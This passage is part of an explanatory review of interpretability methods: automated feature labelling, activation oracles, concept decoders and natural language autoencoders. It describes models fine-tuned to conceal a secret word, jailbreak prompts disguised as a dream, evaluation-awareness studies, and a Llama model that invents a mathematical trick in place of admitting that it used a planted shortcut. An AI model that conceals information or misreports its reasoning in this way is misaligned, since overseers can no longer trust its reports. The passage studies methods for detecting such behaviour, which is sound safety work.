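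These scores depend heavily on the choice of texts. If the second text were "Lunch is on Monday", and the neuron were still inactive throughout, the label "times of day" would no longer make a false prediction there. Its score would rise to 0.91, almost as high as the better label's.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, the ablation score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL ran, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved:

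$$1-\frac{\text{average change in output with predicted activations}}{\text{average change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean}}.$$

A perfect label would score 1. This test took a lot of resources, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most labels scored poorly. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and described most of these as not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht give the average score in layer 10 as 0.147. When Bills and colleagues searched that layer for directions whose activity GPT-4 could predict, instead of using individual neurons, the average rose to 0.718. This suggested that neurons that mix several meanings caused much of the problem.

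### Millions of features

Sparse autoencoders provided directions that might each have a single meaning, and researchers soon applied the same procedure to these directions. The number of labels grew quickly because a single autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing bad labels.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) at the research group EleutherAI built an open pipeline for this scale, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked. They estimated that labeling a million features this way would cost $200. Scoring the labels by simulating activations one token at a time with the same model would cost $18,700 for 100,000 features, over 900 times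 as much per feature.

They therefore replaced predicting exact activations with easier tasks. They reasoned that because a typical feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts, a label should above all separate the texts where the feature is active from those where it isn't. To check the new scores, they had people rate how well 81 labels fitted various texts.

| Method | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
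|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are ones where the feature is active | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Check whether the label makes active excerpts easier to predict | not given | 0.34 |
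| Embedding | Compare a vector for the label with a vector for the excerpt | $50 | 0.32 |

Paulo and colleagues recommend using several of these scoring methods together. For example, a label that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. They also found that labels based only on the strongest activations were precise but missed many weaker ones, while labels based on the whole range tended to be too broad.

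### What a feature does to the output

One feature in the model Gemma 2 9B makes it write words to do with reputation. Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the texts on which this feature is active, but its effect is easy to describe. To score labels of that kind, they let the model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. They then measured how much more probable the label $z$ becomes, in the judgment of another language model, after the changed text:

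$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{text with the feature changed})-\log p(z\mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

A very strong change can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to label, so they compared only changes that moved the output probabilities by the same amount. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high scores. A feature that seems to have no good label may therefore have one that describes its effect.

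Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two ways to label a feature by its effect on the model's output, both of which need little compute. One multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding, which gives a list of the tokens that the feature promotes most. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a label. To test a label, they give it to a judge model along with three texts, and the judge must pick the one written with that feature amplified, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on output usually did better on this test, while labels based on activating texts were usually better at predicting when the feature is active. Combining both sources generally gave the best results.

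Output labels can also reveal activity that a dataset misses. Some features appear "dead" because no text in the dataset activates them. Prompts built from output labels activated 62% of the dead features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from MLP layers.

### Images, mixed neurons and groups

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading when two things tend to appear together. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, report a case where a label based on such images described a bird perched on a branch, but the feature was for the branches. Their alternative needs no example images. They give a model that handles both images and text a blank white image, add the feature's direction to the activations in its vision part, and ask the model what it sees.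 For the same feature, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries.

The researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in one of their scores. With InternVL3, labels written from top images with the active regions highlighted named an animal instead of the background for 125 of these features, while labels from steering never did. Yet the steering labels scored worse overall. An image generated from a steering label activated the feature more than a random image did 66% of the time, compared with 78% for labels from top images. A method that combined the two reached 83%, but it still named an animal for 117 of the 300 features. The test probably fails to detect this mistake because a generated picture of a bird on a branch also contains a branch.

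*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives several labels to neurons that have several meanings. Language models draft a broad description of the texts that activate a neuron, split it into simple conditions and group the similar ones. They then revise a label for each group over several rounds, using its correlation with the real activations as feedback. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had about five groups each, and those in two other models had between two and three. The revisions raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. The labels before and after revision used the same groups, so this comparison shows the value of feedback but not of splitting.

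In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) label groups of neurons that contribute to a particular kind of answer. They start from an attribution graph, which records how strongly parts of the network influenced one another and the output. For each neuron, they calculate how much every input token contributed to its activity and how much the neuron contributed to every likely next token. A program groups neurons for which these values are similar, and language models label each group and score the labels by simulation.

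The study tested this on questions about state capitals, including the one about Dallas. Across eight groups, the automatic labels predicted the influence of input tokens about as well as human labels did (0.774 against 0.779), and they predicted effects on the output better (0.812 against 0.648). For the group that promotes "Austin", they predicted the influence of input tokens much worse than the human label did (0.437 against 0.665). The study also found that, after the first three layers, the preceding eight tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain a neuron's activity. Labels based on the tokens next to an active token may therefore miss the cause of the activity.

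### Wrong labels with high scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best labels from the OpenAI study, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put these into sentences. The neurons were active on only 64% of these sentences, and only 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fitted its label. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

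They attribute the high scores to the problem with "Lunch is on Monday", on a larger scale. Each original score was based on five texts on which the neuron was very active and five random texts. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of this label is wrong, but the score will drop only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the faulty label will almost always get a perfect score.

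Huang and colleagues then tested whether neurons chosen by their labels affect the model's behaviour. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, setting them to their values for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as replacing random ones; numbers were the only exception. Replacing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant tokens had far larger effects. The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

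Human evaluations often have the same limitation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that in most studies, people judge only whether a label fits the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, not whether other inputs that fit the label also activate it.

One reply is that OpenAI hadn't claimed more than this. It warned in its announcement that the labels described correlations, left out effects on the output and might do very badly on unfamiliar texts. Another reply is that neurons were the wrong thing to label, which Huang and colleagues partly accept. Features from sparse autoencoders scored much higher than neurons in tests by Paulo and colleagues, which also included many texts on which a feature was inactive.

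Some features still have false labels, however. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes one as web development instructions, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit that description didn't activate it. Another feature was labelled as third-person singular verbs but was actually active on the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* found this trigger with a model trained on how strongly texts written to fit its own labels activate the feature. Such training directly penalises the false positives that Huang and colleagues reported, and seems the most convincing reply to their findings so far.

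### How much a score shows

Researchers later questioned whether the scores measure much about the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting models. In many settings, labels for the features of these autoencoders scored about as well as labels for features of the trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Labels then scored up to 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

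The labels in these results may still be correct. If a feature in a random network is active on only one word, a label that names that word is accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers. A high score can therefore support a label without showing that the feature reflects anything the network has learned.

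Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on a small model, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring features on one set of texts overlapped with the top ten on another set no more than expected by chance. Detection was the most stable scoring method. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with human ratings, was unreliable even when only the wording of a label changed.

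In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a more basic flaw in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests. The program that builds them marks an average of 1.9 tokens in GPT-2 excerpts where the feature is active, but 3.6 where it is inactive. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number that inactive excerpts receive, has an average accuracy of 96.9% across active and inactive excerpts, compared with 83.8% for language models that use the label. A similar rule that wasn't given that number still got 90.2% on new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

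Chen retested one of the language models without this clue and its score didn't change, so the models didn't seem to be exploiting the marks. Chen also scored labels by simulation on ordinary stretches of text, without such clues. Predictions from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. The labels therefore contain information, though a fuzzing score of 84% is not enough to show this.

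### One part across many texts

Even a perfect label describes only one neuron or feature, across many texts. Someone who wants to understand the activation at "for" in the sentence about Mara's flight needs a description of everything in that activation. The obvious way to get one is to list the labels of all the features active there, which could be several dozen for a single token.

Paulo and colleagues show a few such labels for a sentence in which a man says he spoke with a woman who had an awesome opportunity. The labels cover feminine pronouns, verbs related to necessity or opportunity, and adjectives for expertise. A reader could guess the topic from these labels, but not who had the opportunity or who was talking about it. Chalmers describes this gap between concepts and propositions.

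A label also doesn't specify what a feature contributes on a particular occasion. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron active on full stops. The neuron might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences, and "full stops" would predict its activity equally well in both cases. Similarly, "air travel", "alarms" and "clock times" could all be accurate labels for features active at "for", but they would fit just as well if Mara were getting up to collect somebody else from the airport.

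## The view that a trained model should answer questions about internal states

On the view that a trained model should answer questions about internal states, anyone who wants to know whether Mara is catching a flight or meeting one should ask a language model that has access to the activation. Each reply is right or wrong as an answer to the question asked.

### An activation in place of a word

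A language model represents each word as a vector, and its layers process any vector they receive, wherever it came from. A researcher can give a second copy of the model the prompt "Describe this: ?" and, while the copy runs, replace the vector at the question mark with the activation at "for". Attention can then move information from that vector to later tokens, as it would from an ordinary word, and the copy's description may mention a flight or an early hour. The replacement is possible because the two vectors have the same number of entries. It may work because all layers share one residual stream, so a direction that represents flights in a middle layer may mean something similar in other layers.

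The earliest versions needed no training. *SelfIE* (2024) used a model's existing ability to write text as a way to explain its own internal states. *Patchscopes* (2024) set out the general procedure: choose a text, a token, a model and a layer to copy the activation from, then make the same four choices for where to insert it. Some older methods are special cases of this procedure. The logit lens, for example, amounts to moving an activation from a middle layer straight to the end of the model, where the unembedding converts it into scores for the next token. At the token "for", it might list "four" and "five". Inserting the same activation near the start of the model, in a prompt that asks for a description, lets the model answer in sentences.

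Ordinary training never puts a vector from a middle layer in the place of a word, so a model's response to such a vector is unreliable. When Karvonen and colleagues asked models that had not been trained for the task yes-or-no questions about activations, accuracy was close to chance. They suspect this was due more to the prompt format than to a basic inability.

### Questions with planted answers

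The obvious remedy is to train the model on activations paired with questions and correct answers, but no ready-made set of correct answers exists for activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) solves this by choosing the answers in advance. As Barez and colleagues describe the method, an existing language model writes an instruction designed to give the activations some property, along with questions and answers about that property. For example, the instruction might be to talk like a pirate, and a question might be "What is the assistant's tone?"

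The target model then processes the instruction followed by a user's message, and the researchers record its activations. In some examples they keep only those from the user's message. Its tokens might read "How do I boil an egg?", but attention has already brought information from the instruction into their activations. A copy of the target model, the decoder, receives the activations $h$ and the question $q$, and training adjusts it to make the tokens $a_t$ of the planted answer more probable by minimising

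$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, q,\, h).$$

*LatentQA* reports that the trained decoder beat competing probes at uncovering hidden instructions and at extracting facts about how things are related. The decoder also improved with more data and larger models.

The researchers can't be sure that an activation supports the planted answers, because they know what the instruction was but not how much of it the activation contains. If an instruction has ten details and the activation preserves two, training still rewards the decoder for answering questions about the other eight, which it can do only by guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* criticises the dataset for this reason and suggests that it may encourage both guessing and vagueness.

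### A million training examples

Researchers had mostly tested such decoders on tasks similar to the ones the decoders were trained on. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a model that could answer any question about an activation, and called it an activation oracle. The oracle is usually a copy of the target model with a small set of extra weights, and training changes only those.

The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer, a placeholder token for each activation, and the question, for example "Layer 16: ? Is the flight in the morning?" After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at placeholder $i$:

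$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula keeps the activation's direction but gives it the same length as the vector already there. For example, if the vectors had two entries instead of thousands, $h_i$ could be (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v_i$ could be (0, 200). The program would shrink $v_i$ to (0, 5), and the sum would be (3, 9). Without the rescaling, the sum would be (3, 204), and the oracle's own vector would contribute little to it. Rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, but it discards any information in their length. Pan and colleagues had replaced the vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing it after the second layer, the lengths of the oracle's activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

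The training data are of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the text just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answer LatentQA's questions about the instruction the target model received |

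Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from web pages and chat logs. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, took about ten hours on one high-end GPU.

### The Taboo game

To test whether an oracle can reveal something that the text doesn't, researchers need a target model with a known secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made such models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset. Each model plays Taboo by giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but must never say it. The word appears nowhere in the 300 training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. Other examples train it not to reveal the word when someone demands it. The researchers also mixed in ten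 times as much unrelated chat, because an earlier version trained without it had activations so biased towards the secret that the word was unrealistically easy to read from them.

Karvonen and colleagues gave 20 Taboo models prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The models replied without revealing their secret word. The researchers then passed the models' activations to an oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It also identified the gender that a model had learned to assume for its user 97% of the time, and scored 59% at recovering an encoded instruction, compared with 52% for the best earlier reading method. Methods that ignore activations can do better. Cywiński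 and colleagues recovered the encoded instruction over 90% of the time by writing the opening of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it.

Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a demand without representing the word at all. This may explain the low score of 21%. Giving a good hint, however, does depend on the word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) used activations from models that were giving hints, and an oracle trained on the original model named the word 93% of the time. But unrelated chat made up at most half of the fine-tuning data, which may have made the word easier to read from the activations.

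The oracle's accuracy also depends on which tokens' activations it receives. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions named the secret word 4.4% of the time when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the activation from the token that opens the model's reply. An auditor who doesn't know the word can't compare scores to find the best token.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle did worse when its training activations came from the model under investigation than when they came from the original model. With the more cooperative Taboo models, and no unrelated chat in the fine-tuning data, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. A probe could still find the word inside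 the failing oracles, and removing their extra weights from layers 18 to 23 made it a much more probable answer. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but never helped to answer a question. The experiment covers only five words and one family of models, but it shows that an oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

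### One interface for many questions

An oracle can be asked about a new property without the set of labelled activations that a new probe would require. In its post on the method, Anthropic hopes that oracles can serve as probes "on demand", including for properties that are impractical to label. An oracle can also answer in whole sentences, such as "Mara is meeting someone at the airport", which specify who does what. Chalmers found this kind of content missing from lists of features.

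There is good evidence that oracles can answer questions on subjects that were not in their training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the oracle on three new yes-or-no tasks. The oracle was right 92.5% of the time about the language of a text, 85.3% about the topic of a news story and 84.1% about whether a sentence had a singular or plural subject. Random guessing would be right half the time.

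Oracles can also describe the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice in one area, such as risky investments. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless request for a joke, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and asked the oracle to describe the result. An auditing program could roughly identify the area of the bad advice from these descriptions. It did about as well using them as it did using a specialised method that needed tuning for each task, although the oracle had never been trained on differences.

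Variety in the training data seems to be part of the reason. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on one, two or all three kinds of data in twelve combinations of model and test. Training on all three kinds gave the best score in ten combinations and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Adding a kind of data also adds examples, so they ran another comparison with the total fixed at 400,000. Replacing some of the questions and answers with context prediction still improved most scores. If this trend continues, people could improve oracles by writing more kinds of training task, without first understanding how the target model works.

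Anthropic's post also describes drawbacks. An oracle answers only the questions it is asked, whereas a sparse autoencoder might turn up something unexpected. An oracle also has to generate several tokens to answer one question about one activation, which takes more computing than producing the activation did. A more basic problem is that the oracle can make inferences that the target model hasn't made. In the post's hypothetical example, the target model represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from those facts and report it as the target model's belief.

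### Answers through sixteen concepts

An oracle's answer also gives no indication of which parts of the activation it depends on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, divided the work between two networks to make this visible. An encoder reduces each token's activation to 16 concepts from a learned dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, which is again a copy of the target model with extra weights, receives only these concepts and the question. In symbols, the encoder turns an activation $a$ into

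$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b).$$

The expression in brackets gives each concept a strength, TopK sets all but the 16 largest strengths to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ converts those 16 into a vector for the decoder. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to select concepts useful for many questions.

Most of the training uses ordinary web text. The researchers cut a passage into three pieces of 16 tokens and run the target model on the first two. The encoder compresses the activations from the second piece, and the decoder predicts the third. They then train the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

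In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a large prime number and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a mathematical trick. The concept decoder tended to reveal the hint, and so did a LatentQA decoder, which isn't limited to sixteen concepts. Another test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse. When the prompt disguised a dangerous request as part of a dream, the concept decoder recognised the danger half the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. With another kind of jailbreak, removing the sixteen-concept bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The bottleneck makes the decoder's input easier to inspect, but it can remove relevant information.

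Huang, Choi and colleagues then used the concepts to check surprising answers. When the target model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of 50 such requests, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. The same label also included full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be just as active on harmless requests, which makes it weak support for the decoder's answer. A second case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when asked what the model was considering. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time, and earlier research had corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons.

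### Vague answers and recovered text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the public Qwen3 oracles and reached a much less favourable conclusion. The oracles' answers were often too vague to prove false, and they confidently made up details when the researchers pushed for them. When asked to predict the result of an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of it, an oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. When asked about a logic puzzle with essential information missing, it couldn't identify what was confusing the target model.

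The study attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion, which means answering from nearby text recovered from the activation. The original recipe encourages this because 600,000 of its one million training examples reward an oracle for recovering such text.

To look for text inversion, the researchers examined places where a reasoning model backtracks, meaning it stops and changes its approach. They edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, then asked an oracle why it backtracked. The oracle's correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the model backtracked. Li and colleagues built a stricter test to exclude text inversion, using invented people. According to Karvonen and colleagues, LatentQA decoders did barely better than chance on it.

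The oracle's own knowledge can mislead in a similar way. The study also tested oracles with questions about what Chinese models were concealing on censored topics, and found that the oracles' answers came mainly from their own original training.

Predictive concept decoders are also vulnerable to text inversion. A choice of 16 concepts from 32,768 can carry up to $\log_2\binom{32768}{16}$, or about 196, bits of information per token, not counting the concepts' strengths. About 17 bits are enough to specify any of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens. The bottleneck therefore has more than enough capacity to encode the text itself, although its training doesn't directly reward copying it.

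*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes text inversion an explicit step. One model turns the activation back into text, and another answers questions from that text alone. People can read the text that the answer depends on, but the method can't provide any information about the target model's state that the text leaves out.

Results can also depend on how the question is worded. Huang, Choi and colleagues found their jailbreak results so sensitive to wording that they tried three versions of the question and reported the best for each method. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", and asks again with the options reversed in case the oracle is biased towards the last option.

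An oracle's bias towards one answer can also hide useful information that it has extracted from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles couldn't reliably detect sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes much of this failure to Qwen-based oracles often answering "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But in 83% of pairs of one sycophantic and one ordinary example, it leaned more strongly towards "Yes" on the sycophantic one.

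### The improved oracles of 2026

*Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training in four ways. The most important was replacing LatentQA's questions with a new set. A language model splits a target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The answer should be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. The paper also used the target model's own writing instead of web pages for context prediction, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the injected activation.

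The study also introduced AObench, a set of eleven tests for oracles. Some use the Taboo game, sycophancy or hidden numbers, and others score how specific an answer is or whether it gets the subject badly wrong. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different text. An oracle that only recovers those tokens would give the same answer each time, so different answers suggest that it uses other information in the activations.

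The four changes together raised the average AObench score, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. They also made confabulation more common at first, apparently because specific claims are easier to get wrong, but the finished oracle confabulated less than the original. Doubling the injection strength reduced confabulation the most, raising the score for avoiding it from 79% to 85%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, but answers were still often vague.

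The quality of an oracle's answers also depends on how many tokens' activations it receives. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the activation from the last token alone and 2.10 with those from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's with the full text.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also filter out confabulations. In the Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The researchers then drew ten answers for each activation and kept a word only if at least eight agreed. The remaining words were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of activations produced one. The filter therefore discarded about three-fifths of the cases that the oracle would otherwise have got right. That could suit an auditor who can check only a few suspicions, but not somebody who needs to know that a model has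 no secret.

Even with extra training on specific tasks, the improved oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. This weakens the case for using an oracle when a researcher already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples. The researchers recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its answer. They also expect that natural language autoencoders will eventually be a better starting point for oracles than context prediction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already trained one to answer LatentQA's questions.

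## The view that an explanation should let the internal state be rebuilt

Researchers train an activation oracle on questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. They can avoid this problem by scoring an explanation on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it, because they always have the original activation to compare with the rebuilt one.

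A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models trained together to do well on this test. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and two groups later built NLAs independently. Slava Chalnev described a small version in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs in May 2026 and applied it to several of the company's Claude models.

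### From an activation to text and back

The first model of the pair, the verbalizer, has the same design as the target model. Its prompt is like an activation oracle's, except that it asks for a description in four or five snippets instead of an answer to a specific question. A program scales up the activation vector until it is far longer than a typical embedding, then inserts it in place of one token's embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the extra length helps the vector pass through the early layers almost unchanged and reach layers that can use it.

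The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives the explanation but not the original text. A learned formula then converts its own activation at the last token into a prediction of the hidden one. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the explanation and $R(z)$ the prediction, training minimises the average squared distance

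$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\|h-R(z)\|^2\big],$$

with all activations rescaled to length 1. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to that average is 0.5. If the reconstructor predicts (0.8, 0.6) for the first and gets the second exactly right, its squared errors are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. The FVE is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar FVE, 0.61, for the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6.

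### How the pair learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when they started with two copies of the target model. An untrained copy can't reliably read activations, so the verbalizer wrote nonsense.

They gave both models a warm start instead. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude which features a language model would use to predict the next token, and what it must be "thinking about". They admit that this "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces biases they haven't studied carefully. After the warm start, FVE is typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

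In the main stage, the two models learn from the same explanations in different ways. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the reconstructor's error can't be backpropagated through discrete word choices. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with below-average error more probable. If three explanations of the activation at "for" led to errors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the verbalizer would become more likely to write text like the first and less likely to write text like the third.

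Reconstruction alone doesn't reward readable English. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while FVE went up. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbalizer for drifting. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe such a penalty for their own NLAs, in which the verbalizer in effect maximises

$$-\|h-R(z)\|^2-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(V\,\|\,V_0).$$

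Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $V$ is the verbalizer's current word probabilities, $V_0$ is the probabilities it had when reinforcement learning began, and β is 0.01. A sentence that $V_0$ would almost never have written has to improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the KL penalty.

By the end of training, the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated had an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 high-end GPUs and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The released verbalizer for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, belongs to a pair that has an FVE of 0.752.

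Reading activations also takes a lot of compute. The Claude NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

They also checked whether explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved, using five tests based on information that the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they examined, though some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show progress in training but not special access to the target model.

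The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to ask the right question. An oracle asked whether a user is Russian can guess from the question, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. NLA training also improves question answering. Verbalizers trained further on LatentQA's data became better oracles than one trained on the questions directly from Opus 4.6. However, more reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve the oracles, and context prediction, which takes less compute, often prepared them about as well.

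### Chalnev's version

Chalnev worked with the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The warm start used about 50,000 examples of answering LatentQA's questions and predicting nearby text, instead of summaries by Claude. The verbalizer then wrote four descriptions of up to 128 tokens for each activation, and learned from how well a second model could rebuild the activation from each description.

For 95.7% of 1,000 activations, the nearest match to the rebuilt vector was the activation it came from. The descriptions still often got details wrong, so a description can be specific enough to identify an activation without being accurate. For example, in a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

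Linear probes beat the descriptions on all six classification tasks that Chalnev tried. In a test with simple sums and products, the descriptions never gave the correct answer when it had two digits, although a probe could read its first digit from the same activations every time. The descriptions mostly contained guesses about the surrounding words. Chalnev thinks this happens because the training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, whether or not the text describes the activation.

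### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

If an explanation describes something the target model uses, editing the explanation should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the rhyme before it starts the second line, and the NLA explanations suggested the same for Opus 4.6, because they repeatedly mentioned a rabbit at the line break.

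The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the original activation at the line break:

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{mouse}})-R(z_{\text{rabbit}}),\qquad h\;\to\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

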